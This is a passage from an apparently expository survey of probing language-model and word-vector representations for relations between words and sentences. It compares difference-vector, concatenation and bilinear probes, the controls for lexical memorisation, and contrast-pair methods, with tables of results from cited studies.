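| BERT, 512 tokens (trained on the task) | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.870 |

The small gains may be partly due to the choice of relations. Citizenship was the only one of the nine that linked people with countries, so a classifier could often recognise it from the type of each article without comparing their contents. The hidden layers could also compute some interactions without the extra inputs. A linear probe on paraphrases would have neither advantage, so it should benefit more from those inputs.

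### When the bilinear terms drop out

Hakami, Bollegala and Hayashi (2017), in *Why PairDiff works?*, offer a mathematical argument that subtraction may be enough. They study word pairs and represent the relation between words $h$ and $t$ by a vector:

$$r(h,t) = h^\top \mathbf{A}\, t + P h + Q t$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is a stack of $d$ matrices, one for each entry of the output, and $P$ and $Q$ are ordinary matrices. Subtraction is the special case in which $\mathbf{A}$ is zero and $P$ and $Q$ are identity matrices with opposite signs. The aim is to give pairs in the same relation similar vectors and pairs in different relations dissimilar ones, so the loss is

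$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\lVert r(h,t)-r(h',t')\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\lVert r(h,t)-r(h',t')\rVert^2$$

The theorem assumes that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, that different coordinates are uncorrelated, and that the word pairs are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the expected loss doesn't depend on $\mathbf{A}$, so any penalty on the size of $\mathbf{A}$ makes $\mathbf{A}=0$ the best choice, which leaves only $Ph+Qt$.

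But Hakami and colleagues also show that, under the same conditions, the expected loss of $Ph+Qt$ is zero for every $P$ and $Q$, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer subtracting the vectors to adding them.

The independence condition is the reason. Two pairs in the same relation should have something in common that two pairs in different relations lack. If the pairs are independent in both cases and come from the same overall distribution, the two expectations in $J$ are equal for any formula $r$, so there is nothing to learn. The 2017 proof also relies on the false claim that unit variance implies $\mathbb{E}[h_it_i]=1$. This equality holds only if both words in every pair have the same value in coordinate $i$.

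The food example shows what happens without independence. Let the two relations be "same" and "different" on a coordinate that is +1 or −1 equally often, and so has mean 0 and variance 1. With $r=a\,h\,t$, the output is $a$ for every "same" pair and $-a$ for every "different" pair. The loss is $-4a^2$, so the bilinear term helps, while the linear terms contribute nothing whatever their weights.

The experiments support subtraction more strongly than the theorem does. Hakami and colleagues trained the operator on 40 types of word relation, using six kinds of 50-dimensional word vectors. They penalised $\mathbf{A}$ and restricted $P$ and $Q$ to multiples of the identity, with coefficients $p$ and $q$. In all six cases $\mathbf{A}$ shrank to about zero and $p$ approached $-q$, so the learned operator was close to subtraction. With one of the six kinds, they also tested the operator on two other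 sets of analogies, where it matched subtraction's scores of 35.2% and 41.9%. The bilinear terms therefore added little for these relations and this loss.

Raw transformer activations probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. If a transformer's vectors lie in a narrow cone, as Nguyen and Leng suggest, their average is far from zero. Hakami and colleagues found average correlations between coordinates of at most 0.082, but they measured word vectors, not transformer activations.

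A researcher can enforce the first two conditions by centring the activations and then whitening them, which means applying a linear transformation that removes correlations and equalises variances. Bilinear terms can still be useful after this, because if the transformation is reversible, a bilinear probe with single-sentence terms can express exactly the same scores before and after it. The independence condition fails whenever the relation leaves a usable trace in the vectors, which is the case a probe is meant to detect.

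### A bilinear probe on six word relations

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* tests a bilinear probe on the activations of frozen models. It rejects concatenation partly because a concatenated vector belongs to a space of word pairs, so a boundary there doesn't directly describe where words lie in the model's own space. It also cites results from computer vision and machine learning in which concatenation captured interactions poorly.

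The probe has a matrix $W_r$ for each relation $r$ and turns the scores $z_r=e_w^\top W_r e_v$ into probabilities, where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the activation vectors of the two words. For a fixed first word, the score is linear in the second, with weights $W_r^\top e_w$, so the boundary that separates words related to "robin" from other words can have a different direction from the one for "leg". In a concatenation probe, the first word only shifts the threshold, so the boundaries for different first words are parallel.

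The words came from articles in which people had labelled the sense of each noun. This yielded 2,704,528 pairs of word occurrences, including 500,000 unrelated ones. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences, and no word in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs, even in another form such as the plural. The researchers also trained probes on random vectors of the same length and subtracted their scores, to remove whatever a probe could achieve from the frequencies of the labels alone. The resulting F1 scores, for final-layer vectors, were:

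| Second word's relation to the first | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general (robin, bird) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| More specific (bird, robin) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole (leg, body) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part (body, leg) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Opposite (day, night) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
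| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

FastText gives each word one vector regardless of context. The other three models are transformers, and in all of them the four asymmetric relations scored higher than synonyms and opposites. The algebraic limit on difference probes can't explain this, because a bilinear probe can express symmetric relations.

The amount of data doesn't explain it either. Llama scored 0.10 on synonyms, which had 1,637 distinct pairs of word senses, and 0.27 on wholes, which had only 353. The paper suggests that learning from the contexts that words occur in captures relatedness better than it captures similarity of meaning.

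Another possible explanation is that asymmetric relations leave cues in single words, such as features that mark "animal" as a category word. The probe can use these cues if the activations have a non-zero average. Neither the random vectors nor the separation of training and test words removes the cues. A one-sided baseline would show how much of the advantage they account for.

The paper also measured how often the probe gave the right answer in both orders, for example "more general" for robin and bird and "more specific" for bird and robin. With Llama's vectors, it did so for 25% of the "more general" pairs (18 percentage points above the random-vector probes) and 3% of the synonyms (2 points above). The training set contained only one order of each pair, so the probe had to generalise to the other.

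A researcher could guarantee consistency between the two orders by making the synonym matrix symmetric and using the transpose of the "more general" matrix for "more specific". That might improve accuracy by reducing the number of weights, but the consistency would then come from the probe's design and would no longer be evidence about the model.

For chains such as robin–bird–animal, the researchers trained the probe only on direct links and tested it on indirect ones. Llama's scores stayed more than 0.10 above those of the random-vector probes for links of two to six steps, and fell below them at nine steps. The results are modest evidence that the activations contain these relations in bilinear form. Even a much higher score would not show whether the models store them that way.

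### The cost of a richer probe

When the two sentences are encoded separately, a difference probe can only compare their positions on one scale, so success on new sentences implies that the representations contain such a scale. A bilinear probe can learn a much more complicated comparison from the labels. For example, if the activations only identify each word, $W$ can store a list of opposites from the training pairs. The probe would then classify "hot" and "cold" as opposites even if nothing in the model's representations connected them.

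If 4,096 sentence vectors of width 4,096 are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, an unrestricted $W$ can assign any score to each of the 16.8 million ordered pairs of those sentences. If the rows of $H$ are the sentence vectors and $M$ is the table of desired scores, then $W=H^{-1}M(H^{-1})^\top$ produces those scores. With a separate $W$ for each of the seven labels in the word-relation experiment, the probe has about 117 million weights, but the 2.2 million related pairs in that experiment came from only 9,625 distinct pairs of word senses.

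Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how readily probes memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and isn't a transformer, to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb a subject belongs to. For comparison, they made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary a rule that made its "parent" the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which rule goes with which word.

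| Probe | Grammatical parent | Control task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with dropout | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

Dropout, which randomly sets some of the inputs to zero during training, reduced the bilinear probe's memorisation and slightly improved its accuracy on the real task. The network with a hidden layer was more accurate on grammar, but it learned the arbitrary rules equally well, so its higher accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents more grammar than the bilinear probe detected.

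Hewitt and Liang also trained a bilinear probe on the output of an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. This probe found the right parent 79.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% for a probe on ELMo's first layer. The probe could therefore reach most of that accuracy without anything ELMo had learned about combining words in context.

A bilinear probe needs a split in which no word or sentence appears in both the training and the test pairs, because if only the pairs are held out, the probe can still benefit from memorising individual words or sentences. Restricting the rank also helps. A researcher can start with a single product, $(l\cdot h_1)(r\cdot h_2)$, and increase the rank only while accuracy on new sentences improves. If a rank of 2 or 3 is enough, the probe relies on a few directions that the researcher can examine, rather than on millions of separate weights.

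## Experiments on words, documents and transformer activations

Difference vectors became popular through a result on single words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that in word vectors learned from text, each relation has its own characteristic offset. In the best-known example, the word closest to the vector

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}}$$

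is "queen", even though nobody trained the vectors to solve analogies.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) tests such offsets on 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. For one type of question, the researchers listed 68 large American cities with their states, then combined these pairs at random to make about 2,500 analogies. An answer counts as correct only if the nearest word is exactly the expected one, so synonyms count as mistakes.

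The test is lenient in other respects. The offset only has to land closer to the expected word than to any other word in the vocabulary, which can happen even if the two pairs' difference vectors point in quite different directions. Every question also has an answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a method can tell related words from unrelated ones. A classifier trained on difference vectors can fail because the vectors for a relation point in different directions, or because it can't recognize unrelated pairs.

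### Fifteen relations between words

In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) examined the difference vectors themselves. They collected 12,458 word pairs in 15 relations, including general and specific terms (animal, dog), wholes and parts (airplane, cockpit), actions and their objects (zip, coat), collective nouns (army, ants) and several verb forms (know, knew). They left out synonyms because the difference between two synonyms is expected to be short but has no typical direction. Each word had one fixed vector, so the two words in a pair were encoded separately.

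The first experiment grouped the difference vectors by similarity, without labels, and tested whether the groups matched the relations. The score was the V-measure, which is 1 if every group contains a single relation and every relation falls into a single group. The best word vectors, from word2vec, scored about 0.36, and the two oldest sets scored about 0.21.

The average combines very different results for grammatical and semantic relations. About 90% of the pairs like "accept" and "accepts" were in one group. Part–whole pairs were split among separate groups for weapons, dwellings, vehicles and other topics. Collective nouns, as in the pair "ambush" and "tigers", were in a large mixed group of pairs whose second word was an animal. In these cases, the difference vector mostly reflected what the words were about.

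The results looked far better with labelled training data. Vylomova and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to tell nine of the relations apart and tested it by cross-validation. Its F-score was 0.97, compared with 0.84 for a baseline that gave every pair the most common label in its group. Two relations, part–whole and action–object, made up 77% of the pairs and so dominate both averages. But the classifier also did well on relations that the baseline missed almost entirely, such as plurals (0.83 against 0.00) and collective nouns (0.95 against 0.19).

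A linear classifier can therefore find useful directions that clustering misses. However, the test was easy in one respect, because every pair belonged to one of the nine relations. The classifier could recognise a past-tense pair just from the presence of two verbs, the second in the past tense.

Vylomova and colleagues next trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation and tested it on equal numbers of related and random word pairs. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell sharply for several relations. For example, the past-tense classifier wrongly accepted "turn" and "took", and the part–whole classifier wrongly accepted "series" and "radio". The training data had contained no unrelated pairs, whose difference vectors can lie anywhere in the space.

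They then retrained the classifiers with two kinds of artificial negative example: related pairs in reverse order, and related pairs whose second word was replaced with a random second word from the same relation, so that "know" might be paired with "took".

| Relation | Precision, recall without negatives | Precision, recall with negatives |
|---|---|---|
| General term (animal, dog) | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.99, 0.84 |
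| Part (airplane, cockpit) | 0.13, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.84 |
| Action on an object (zip, coat) | 0.44, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.90 |
| Past tense (know, knew) | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.97, 0.84 |
| Collective noun (army, ants) | 0.43, 0.74 | 0.97, 0.41 |
| Prefix "re-" (vote, revote) | 1.00, 0.29 | 1.00, 0.13 |

The F-score rose from 0.24 to 0.89 for parts and wholes. It rose only from 0.55 to 0.57 for collective nouns, because the stricter classifier also rejected most of the genuine pairs, such as "run" and "salmon", though it accepted "herd" and "horses".

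These gains may not carry over to a linear probe, because this part of the study switched to a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel, which can draw a closed boundary around a cluster of difference vectors. A linear classifier learns almost nothing from shuffled pairs. It could benefit from reversed pairs, but nobody reports how much of the improvement came from them.

The researchers also repeated the test with no words shared between training and test pairs, so that the classifiers could not rely on memorised words. The precision of the original classifiers fell quickly as the researchers added random pairs, up to five times the number of related ones. The precision of classifiers trained with artificial negatives fell only slightly, but their recall was much lower.

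### Parts and wholes in Llama 2

The topical groups of part–whole pairs reappear in a much larger model. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a part–whole direction in the transformer Llama 2 7B. They used the vectors that represent input tokens and those used to choose the next token, from both the base model and its chat version. Neither kind of vector depends on context, so each word was encoded separately.

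One experiment used whitened vectors. Each of 1,742 part-whole pairs, such as "wheel" and "car", was scored by how far its part-minus-whole difference pointed along the average difference of all the other pairs. Random pairs scored 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

Between 69% and 73% of the real pairs scored above zero, depending on the vectors used. The average direction would therefore identify the part about 70% of the time if the two words were given in random order. Recognising the relation is harder. Only 10–14% of real pairs scored higher than the highest-scoring random pair. Of the 3,249 pairs that the chatbot version had listed as parts and wholes, about 81% scored above zero and 20–28% scored higher than every random pair.

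Proietti and Lenci then computed a separate direction for each of four categories. These are the average scores for the chatbot version's output vectors:

| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Pairs align strongly with the direction for their own category and hardly at all with the directions for other categories. The researchers conclude that the model has linear representations of "part of a vehicle" and "part of a bird", but no general linear representation of "part of".

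The scores within categories are probably too high, though. The vehicle set has 51 pairs but only seven different wholes, so on average about seven pairs subtract the same vector, such as the one for "car". That alone makes their differences more similar, whether or not the model represents anything about parts. The near-zero scores between categories don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence.

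A linear probe could still do well without a general direction by adding up the directions for the categories in its training data. If $k$ equally common categories have perpendicular directions and each pair scores $a$ along its own category's direction, each pair scores $a/\sqrt{k}$ along the combined direction. With the four categories above, that is about 18, still far outside the range of random pairs. For the same vectors, the average over all 1,742 pairs was 8.6, as about 17 such categories would produce. High accuracy on new pairs from familiar categories is therefore weak evidence of a general relation. A better test would be to train the probe on vehicles, mammals and buildings and see whether it works on birds.

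### Duplicate questions and forum replies

In *Evaluating the Utility of Document Embedding Vector Difference for Relation Learning*, Zhang and Baldwin (2019) extended the method from words to whole texts. They encoded each text separately and trained a linear support vector machine on the differences between the texts' vectors. The encoders ranged from averages of word vectors to InferSent, a recurrent network trained to recognise entailment.

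Their first task was to find duplicate questions on 12 StackExchange forums. Being a duplicate is a symmetric relation, so they used the absolute difference instead of the signed one. The data contained 5,000 non-duplicate pairs for every duplicate pair.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averaged word2vec vectors | 0.75 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network trained on paraphrases | 0.90 |
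| InferSent | 0.91 |
| Cosine similarity of doc2vec vectors | 0.91 |

The last method, from earlier work, needs no classifier. It did equally well, which suggests that duplicates were close together and that learning which coordinates to compare added little. InferSent also had an advantage because its training objective used the absolute difference between sentence vectors. This advantage was probably small, since the network trained on paraphrases never used that difference and came within 0.01 of InferSent.

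An AUROC of 0.91 is also less impressive when related pairs are so rare. With 100 duplicates among 500,000 other pairs, a duplicate would rank below about 45,000 of the others on average.

The second task was to label replies in a technical help forum with one of 12 dialogue acts, such as answering a question or correcting an error in one. The data contained 1,332 posts, each linked to the post it responded to. This time the researchers used the signed difference. The best encoder, a plain average of word2vec vectors, had an F1 of 0.65, while InferSent scored 0.56. A rule that labels the first post in every thread a question and all later posts answers scored 0.64 without using the text.

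The classifier recognised only the three most common labels with any reliability, and its F1 was close to zero for the rare ones. Its success on one of the three had little to do with language, because the dataset links an opening question to itself, which makes the difference vector exactly zero. The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.9 on this label by detecting zeros.

The same quirk explains why the better encoders did worse. Posts in a thread discuss the same problem, so an encoder that captures meaning well gives them similar vectors. The differences between these vectors are close to zero, so the classifier mislabels the posts as opening questions. Zhang and Baldwin also blame the small number of examples of rare labels and the lack of information about each post's author and position in the thread. A system with access to such information had reached 0.78. The experiment is weak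 evidence that differences can't capture dialogue acts, since much of the information that distinguishes these acts wasn't in the text.

### Which situation is more pleasant?

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test on transformer sentence vectors. It uses pairs of short scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, about 14,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for the main test. Many pairs are closely matched. In one pair, the narrator eats something that turns out to be sour, an apple in one scenario and a laundry pod in the other. The researchers ran each scenario through the model separately, without changing its weights.

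They reduced the vectors to a few principal components, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which scenario was more pleasant. They did this in two ways. In "single mode" they applied PCA to the scenarios' vectors, then subtracted the results. In "paired mode" they subtracted the vectors first, then applied PCA to the differences.

Both modes give the classifier a difference vector. If PCA subtracts an average $\mu$ and multiplies by a matrix $A$, then in single mode the input is

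$$A(h_1-\mu) - A(h_2-\mu) = A(h_1-h_2)$$

The modes differ only in which directions $A$ keeps. Single mode keeps the directions along which scenarios vary most, which may include differences in topic. Paired mode keeps those along which the members of a pair differ most, so a topic they share has less influence. Paired mode did slightly better on average, but the gap was small and varied across model families, and Freire and colleagues have low confidence in it. A small gap fits the algebra, since the choice of mode matters less as the researcher keeps more components.

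In single mode, the first principal component of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that produces text vectors, predicted the more pleasant scenario with 73.9% accuracy on its own. Training determined only the component's sign and a threshold. BERT-large had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the entire training set. The best result with 300 components was 81.8%, and other researchers had reached 88% by prompting GPT-4.

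The dataset's creators designed it to vary in pleasantness, so pleasantness may not be the most prominent feature of the model's vectors in general. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that designing the dataset this way is a form of supervision. The 81.8% is better evidence, because the classifier could choose among 300 directions and had to generalise to new pairs.

The task also suits a difference probe very well, because the right answer for every pair depends only on where the two scenarios fall on a single scale.

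### Rankings without labels

A researcher can look for such a scale without knowing the right order of any pair. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapted contrast-consistent search to ranking lists, such as countries by size or adjectives by intensity. The experiments used six datasets and three models: DeBERTa and GPT-2, with just over 100 million parameters each, and MPT-7B, with seven billion.

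One version puts two items in a prompt and asks whether the first ranks higher, with "Yes" or "No" appended. This is joint encoding, and it needs a prompt for every pair. The other version puts each item in its own prompt, such as a statement about the size of one country with the answer left blank. A linear probe then gives each item a score $f$, and the loss compares the scores. For items A and B and a chosen margin $m$, one of the losses is

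$$\min\big(\max(0,\,f(A)-f(B)+m),\;\max(0,\,f(B)-f(A)+m)\big)$$

The first term is small if B scores well above A, and the second if A scores well above B. The loss uses whichever is smaller because no label says which order is right. The expression simplifies to

$$\max\big(0,\;m-|f(A)-f(B)|\big)$$

so the loss only pushes the items apart on the scale. A second loss uses triplets and requires each item to be clearly closer to one of the two others, again without saying which.

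The ranking criterion, such as size or intensity, appears only in the wording of the prompt and not in either loss, so the probe could satisfy the loss with any feature that spreads the items out. Stoehr and colleagues describe a similar concern from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), that contrast-consistent search may find the most prominent feature rather than what the model knows. They reply that they mainly want accurate rankings, which they can check.

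Probing produced better rankings than prompting with DeBERTa and GPT-2, and rankings at least as good with MPT-7B. The triplet loss did best for all three models. It uses a separate prompt for each item, so the best results didn't require putting two items in the same prompt. In some datasets, however, the items weren't fully separated, because the prompt also included shared background, such as a news article that mentioned all the people and organisations to be ranked.

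Without labels, either end of the probe's scale could be the top, so Stoehr and colleagues count a ranking and its exact reverse as equally good. A random order then gets 69% of the pairs right on average for four items, and 66% for five. The comparison with prompting is still fair because the same rule applies to both, but accuracies in the seventies would be weak evidence that either method ranks the items well.

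The direction the probe learned from some lists also worked on others, particularly on lists of the same kind, such as sets of adjectives or product reviews. The unsupervised probe performed nearly as well as one trained with labels, especially on the datasets with few lists, where the supervised probe may have overfitted.

### Contrast pairs

The largest experiments on transformer activations use contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues turned ten datasets into questions with two possible answers and made a contrast pair from each question. After centring, they took the first principal component of the differences and divided the examples by whether their scores on it were above or below zero. They tested this on 400 questions per dataset (200 for the smallest) and averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings.

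| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, calibrated | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| First component of differences | 65.7% | 77.0% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

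The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the datasets. "Calibrated" means the researchers adjusted the model's answers so that each option came up half the time.

The first component beat prompting by 2.9 points on average, with most of the gain coming from T5 and GPT-J. It was 13.6 points below logistic regression, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of using labels. The logistic regression received both vectors of each pair, not their difference, so it could use information that subtraction removes.

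The first component was less sensitive than prompting to misleading text. When a series of absurd answers preceded each question, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% with prompting and from 78.8% to 76.7% with the first component. However, correct answers had a similar effect, so the text may have disrupted the model because it was unusual rather than because it was false.

These averages are only indirect evidence about relations between sentences. Two of the datasets concern entailment and related judgements, and two involve choosing the more plausible continuation of a text. Others involve judging a single text, such as whether a review is positive. Even for entailment, both prompts contain both sentences. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had also been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so they had already learned to compare two sentences in one input.

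Maiya and colleagues applied the same idea to pairwise judgements, using models from four families with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. In three of their six main datasets, the task is to judge which of two summaries or stories is better on some quality, such as coherence. The other three test common sense, and the tasks are to choose the ending that suits a story, the more sensible answer to a question about a passage, and the earlier of two events in a story.

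The experiments compared two probes with prompting, which was run with each pair in both orders to average out any preference for the first item. The probe without labels, again the first principal component, beat prompting in every case except the smallest Qwen model. Within a model family, a small model with this probe almost always beat a much larger model with prompting. Logistic regression on the differences, trained with 5,000 labels, did better still.

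Maiya and colleagues also fine-tuned the three Gemma 2 models on 5,000 examples, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The logistic regression beat both methods at every model size. Fine-tuning went through the examples only once, and the researchers expect it to overtake the probe with enough data. The result therefore shows that a probe works well with few labels, but not that it can extract everything the model could learn to express.

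The researchers also trained the probes on ordinary pairs of answers to instructions and tested them on pairs designed to fool a language model acting as judge. Llama 3.1 70B did worse on these pairs with every method, though on all but one set its performance dropped less with the probes than with prompting.

The transfer experiment again used Llama 3.1 70B, with each probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other five. The scores below are F1, averaged over the five training datasets.

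| Test dataset | Logistic regression | First component |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (NEWSROOM) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Short stories (HANNA) | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Story endings (ROCStories) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Questions about passages (MCTACO) | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Order of events (CaTeRS) | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The first component transferred better on every dataset, and its score hardly depended on the training dataset. On news summaries from NEWSROOM, it scored 0.77 with all five training datasets. The components from different datasets were also similar, with most cosines above 0.7 in absolute value, whereas the directions from logistic regression were nearly perpendicular to one another. Training with labels evidently made the probe rely on features specific to each dataset.

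The design of the prompts suggests that the probe uses a single direction for "this statement is correct", which would be enough for all six tasks. Both prompts in a contrast pair contain both items, so the model can already compare them, and the probe only has to detect which final statement fits the result. This explanation is simpler than one in which the same direction represents both "more coherent than" and "happened before", which would be surprising.

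The results across layers also fit that reading. In tests on chatbot answers, the first component's F1 jumped from about 0.5 to about 0.8, at an earlier layer in larger models, whereas logistic regression improved gradually. If the comparison becomes the most prominent difference between the prompts only at a certain layer, PCA will miss it in earlier layers, even where a classifier trained with labels can detect it.

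### Which relations do well

Difference vectors have worked best for graded comparisons and closely matched pairs, and worst for tasks with many classes or with unrelated pairs. This pattern appears even when the encoder stays the same. Of the vectors Zhang and Baldwin tested, InferSent's were the best on duplicates but did worse on dialogue acts than a rule that ignores the text. Word2vec's difference vectors separated verb forms cleanly but scattered part-whole pairs by topic. The choice of encoder may still explain some of the difference, since most of the poor results come from models that predate large transformers.

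The algebra predicts this pattern. A graded comparison needs only one scale, and matching the items in a pair cancels their shared topic. But when there are many relations, each needs its own typical offset, and a linear classifier on differences can't isolate unrelated pairs.

None of the studies with large transformers ran the most useful test, which would be to encode sentences separately and train a linear probe to classify their differences into many relations, with unrelated pairs included. Proietti and Lenci studied single words out of context, and the other studies either compared items on one scale or gave the model both items together. The weak results on this kind of task come from older encoders and small datasets, so a modern model might do considerably better, although a linear classifier would still be limited in what it can express.

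## Shortcuts that raise accuracy, and the controls that expose them

A difference probe can score well on new pairs without detecting the relation its labels describe. It may have memorised which words tend to appear in positive pairs, or learned a cue such as sentence length. Subtraction blocks only some of these shortcuts.

### Memorised members

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) describes "lexical memorization", in which a classifier learns to associate a particular word in a particular slot with a label. If most training pairs that end in "animal" are positive, the classifier can accept any pair ending in "animal" and ignore the first word.

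The experiments used five datasets of noun pairs, and the task was to decide whether the first word entails the second, as "cat" entails "animal". Some classifiers received only the identity of the second word, so they could only memorise. Others also received vectors built from the contexts in which words occur. In a second test, no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The scores are F1.

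| Dataset | Identity of second word, shared words | Identity and vectors, shared words | Best classifier, no shared words | Second word's vector only, no shared words | Cosine similarity, no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with similar contexts | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Category pairs, shuffled for negatives | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
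| Many kinds of relation | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Medical terms | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

On BLESS, a dataset built around 200 concrete nouns, the second word's identity alone gave an F1 of 0.960, and the vectors added nothing. When the training and test sets shared no words, the best classifier scored 0.665, barely more than one given only the second word. The exception is the dataset with shuffled negatives, where the second word alone scored 0.663, about the same as accepting every pair (0.667), because the same words appear in both classes.

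Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, exposed the same problem by replacing each word's vector with a random one. Their linear classifiers reached over 95% accuracy on pairs from BLESS with real vectors, but did about as well with random ones. After they removed every training pair that contained a test word, accuracy with random vectors never exceeded 52%. With real vectors, the classifiers scored 74% on the difference, 68% on the concatenation and 75% on the second word's vector alone.

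They then built a dataset from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in which no word appears twice in the same slot. Half of the negatives are reversed pairs and half are words in the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". The difference scored 75%, concatenation 74% and the second word alone 69%, so the first word helped a little. But an untrained rule that treats the word with more distinct contexts as the general one scored 70%.

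### Why subtraction does not prevent it

A difference probe scores a pair by $f(s_2)-f(s_1)$. Suppose "animal" has the extreme value $M$ on this scale, and the values of ordinary nouns lie between $-m$ and $m$. For every ordinary first word,

$$M-m \;\le\; f(\text{animal})-f(s_1) \;\le\; M+m$$

If $M-m$ exceeds the threshold, the probe accepts all these pairs. With $M=6$, $m=1$ and a threshold of 3, it classifies both "cat" and "banana" as kinds of animal.

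Subtraction helps only if both words have extreme values. If "animal" and "plant" both score 6, their difference is zero and the probe rejects the pair. A concatenation probe can ignore the first word and accept the pair. *HyperLex* reports that its regression models made this kind of mistake, giving high scores to "plant" as a type of "animal" when the training and test pairs shared words.

Levy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for support vector machines, which score a new pair $(x,y)$ by its similarity to training pairs $(x_s,y_s)$. For concatenated vectors and for differences, the similarities are

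$$x\cdot x_s + y\cdot y_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad x\cdot x_s + y\cdot y_s - x\cdot y_s - y\cdot x_s$$

The two extra terms for differences penalise a first word that resembles the category words from training. Neither formula contains $x\cdot y$, which would measure whether the two words are related. A quadratic classifier can express an interaction between the words, even if it fails to learn a useful one, because squaring the first formula produces the term $2(x\cdot x_s)(y\cdot y_s)$, which amounts to a bilinear form. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, say that polynomial versions have the same flaw as these formulas.

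Roller and Erk, in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, compared both inputs on four of the same sources of word pairs, also without shared words. These are the F1 scores of linear classifiers in the two studies:

| Dataset | Difference, Levy and colleagues | Concatenation, Levy and colleagues | Difference, Roller and Erk | Concatenation, Roller and Erk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.634 | 0.440 | 0.612 |
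| Category pairs, shuffled for negatives | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| Many kinds of relation | 0.694 | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.693 |
| Medical terms | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.195 | 0.218 |

Neither input consistently scores higher. On BLESS, the higher-scoring input changes between the studies, which used different word vectors and splits. A linear classifier learns nothing from exactly shuffled pairs, so the scores above 0.667 in the second row suggest that the words in the two classes weren't exactly balanced.

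Removing shared words stops a classifier from memorising individual words, but the classifier can still learn what category words have in common. Roller and Erk found that few of the words closest to their classifier's weights came from the training data. The weights instead matched contexts like "such as" and "including", which often follow a category word, as in "animals such as cats". *Hypernyms under Siege* gives the example of "device" in the training pairs and "appliance" in the test pairs. Both are typical category words, and their vectors are similar.

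To detect this, Levy and colleagues recombined the members of true test pairs into false ones, such as "banana" and "animal". Across all datasets, their classifiers accepted false pairs at about 0.935 times the rate of true pairs. A linear probe can hardly avoid this, because its average score over all possible recombinations equals its average score on the true pairs. Both are the average of $f(s_2)$ minus the average of $f(s_1)$. Adding the similarity of the two words to the classifier lowered the ratio to 0.618, but improved overall performance only slightly.

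### When a one-sided baseline misses the problem

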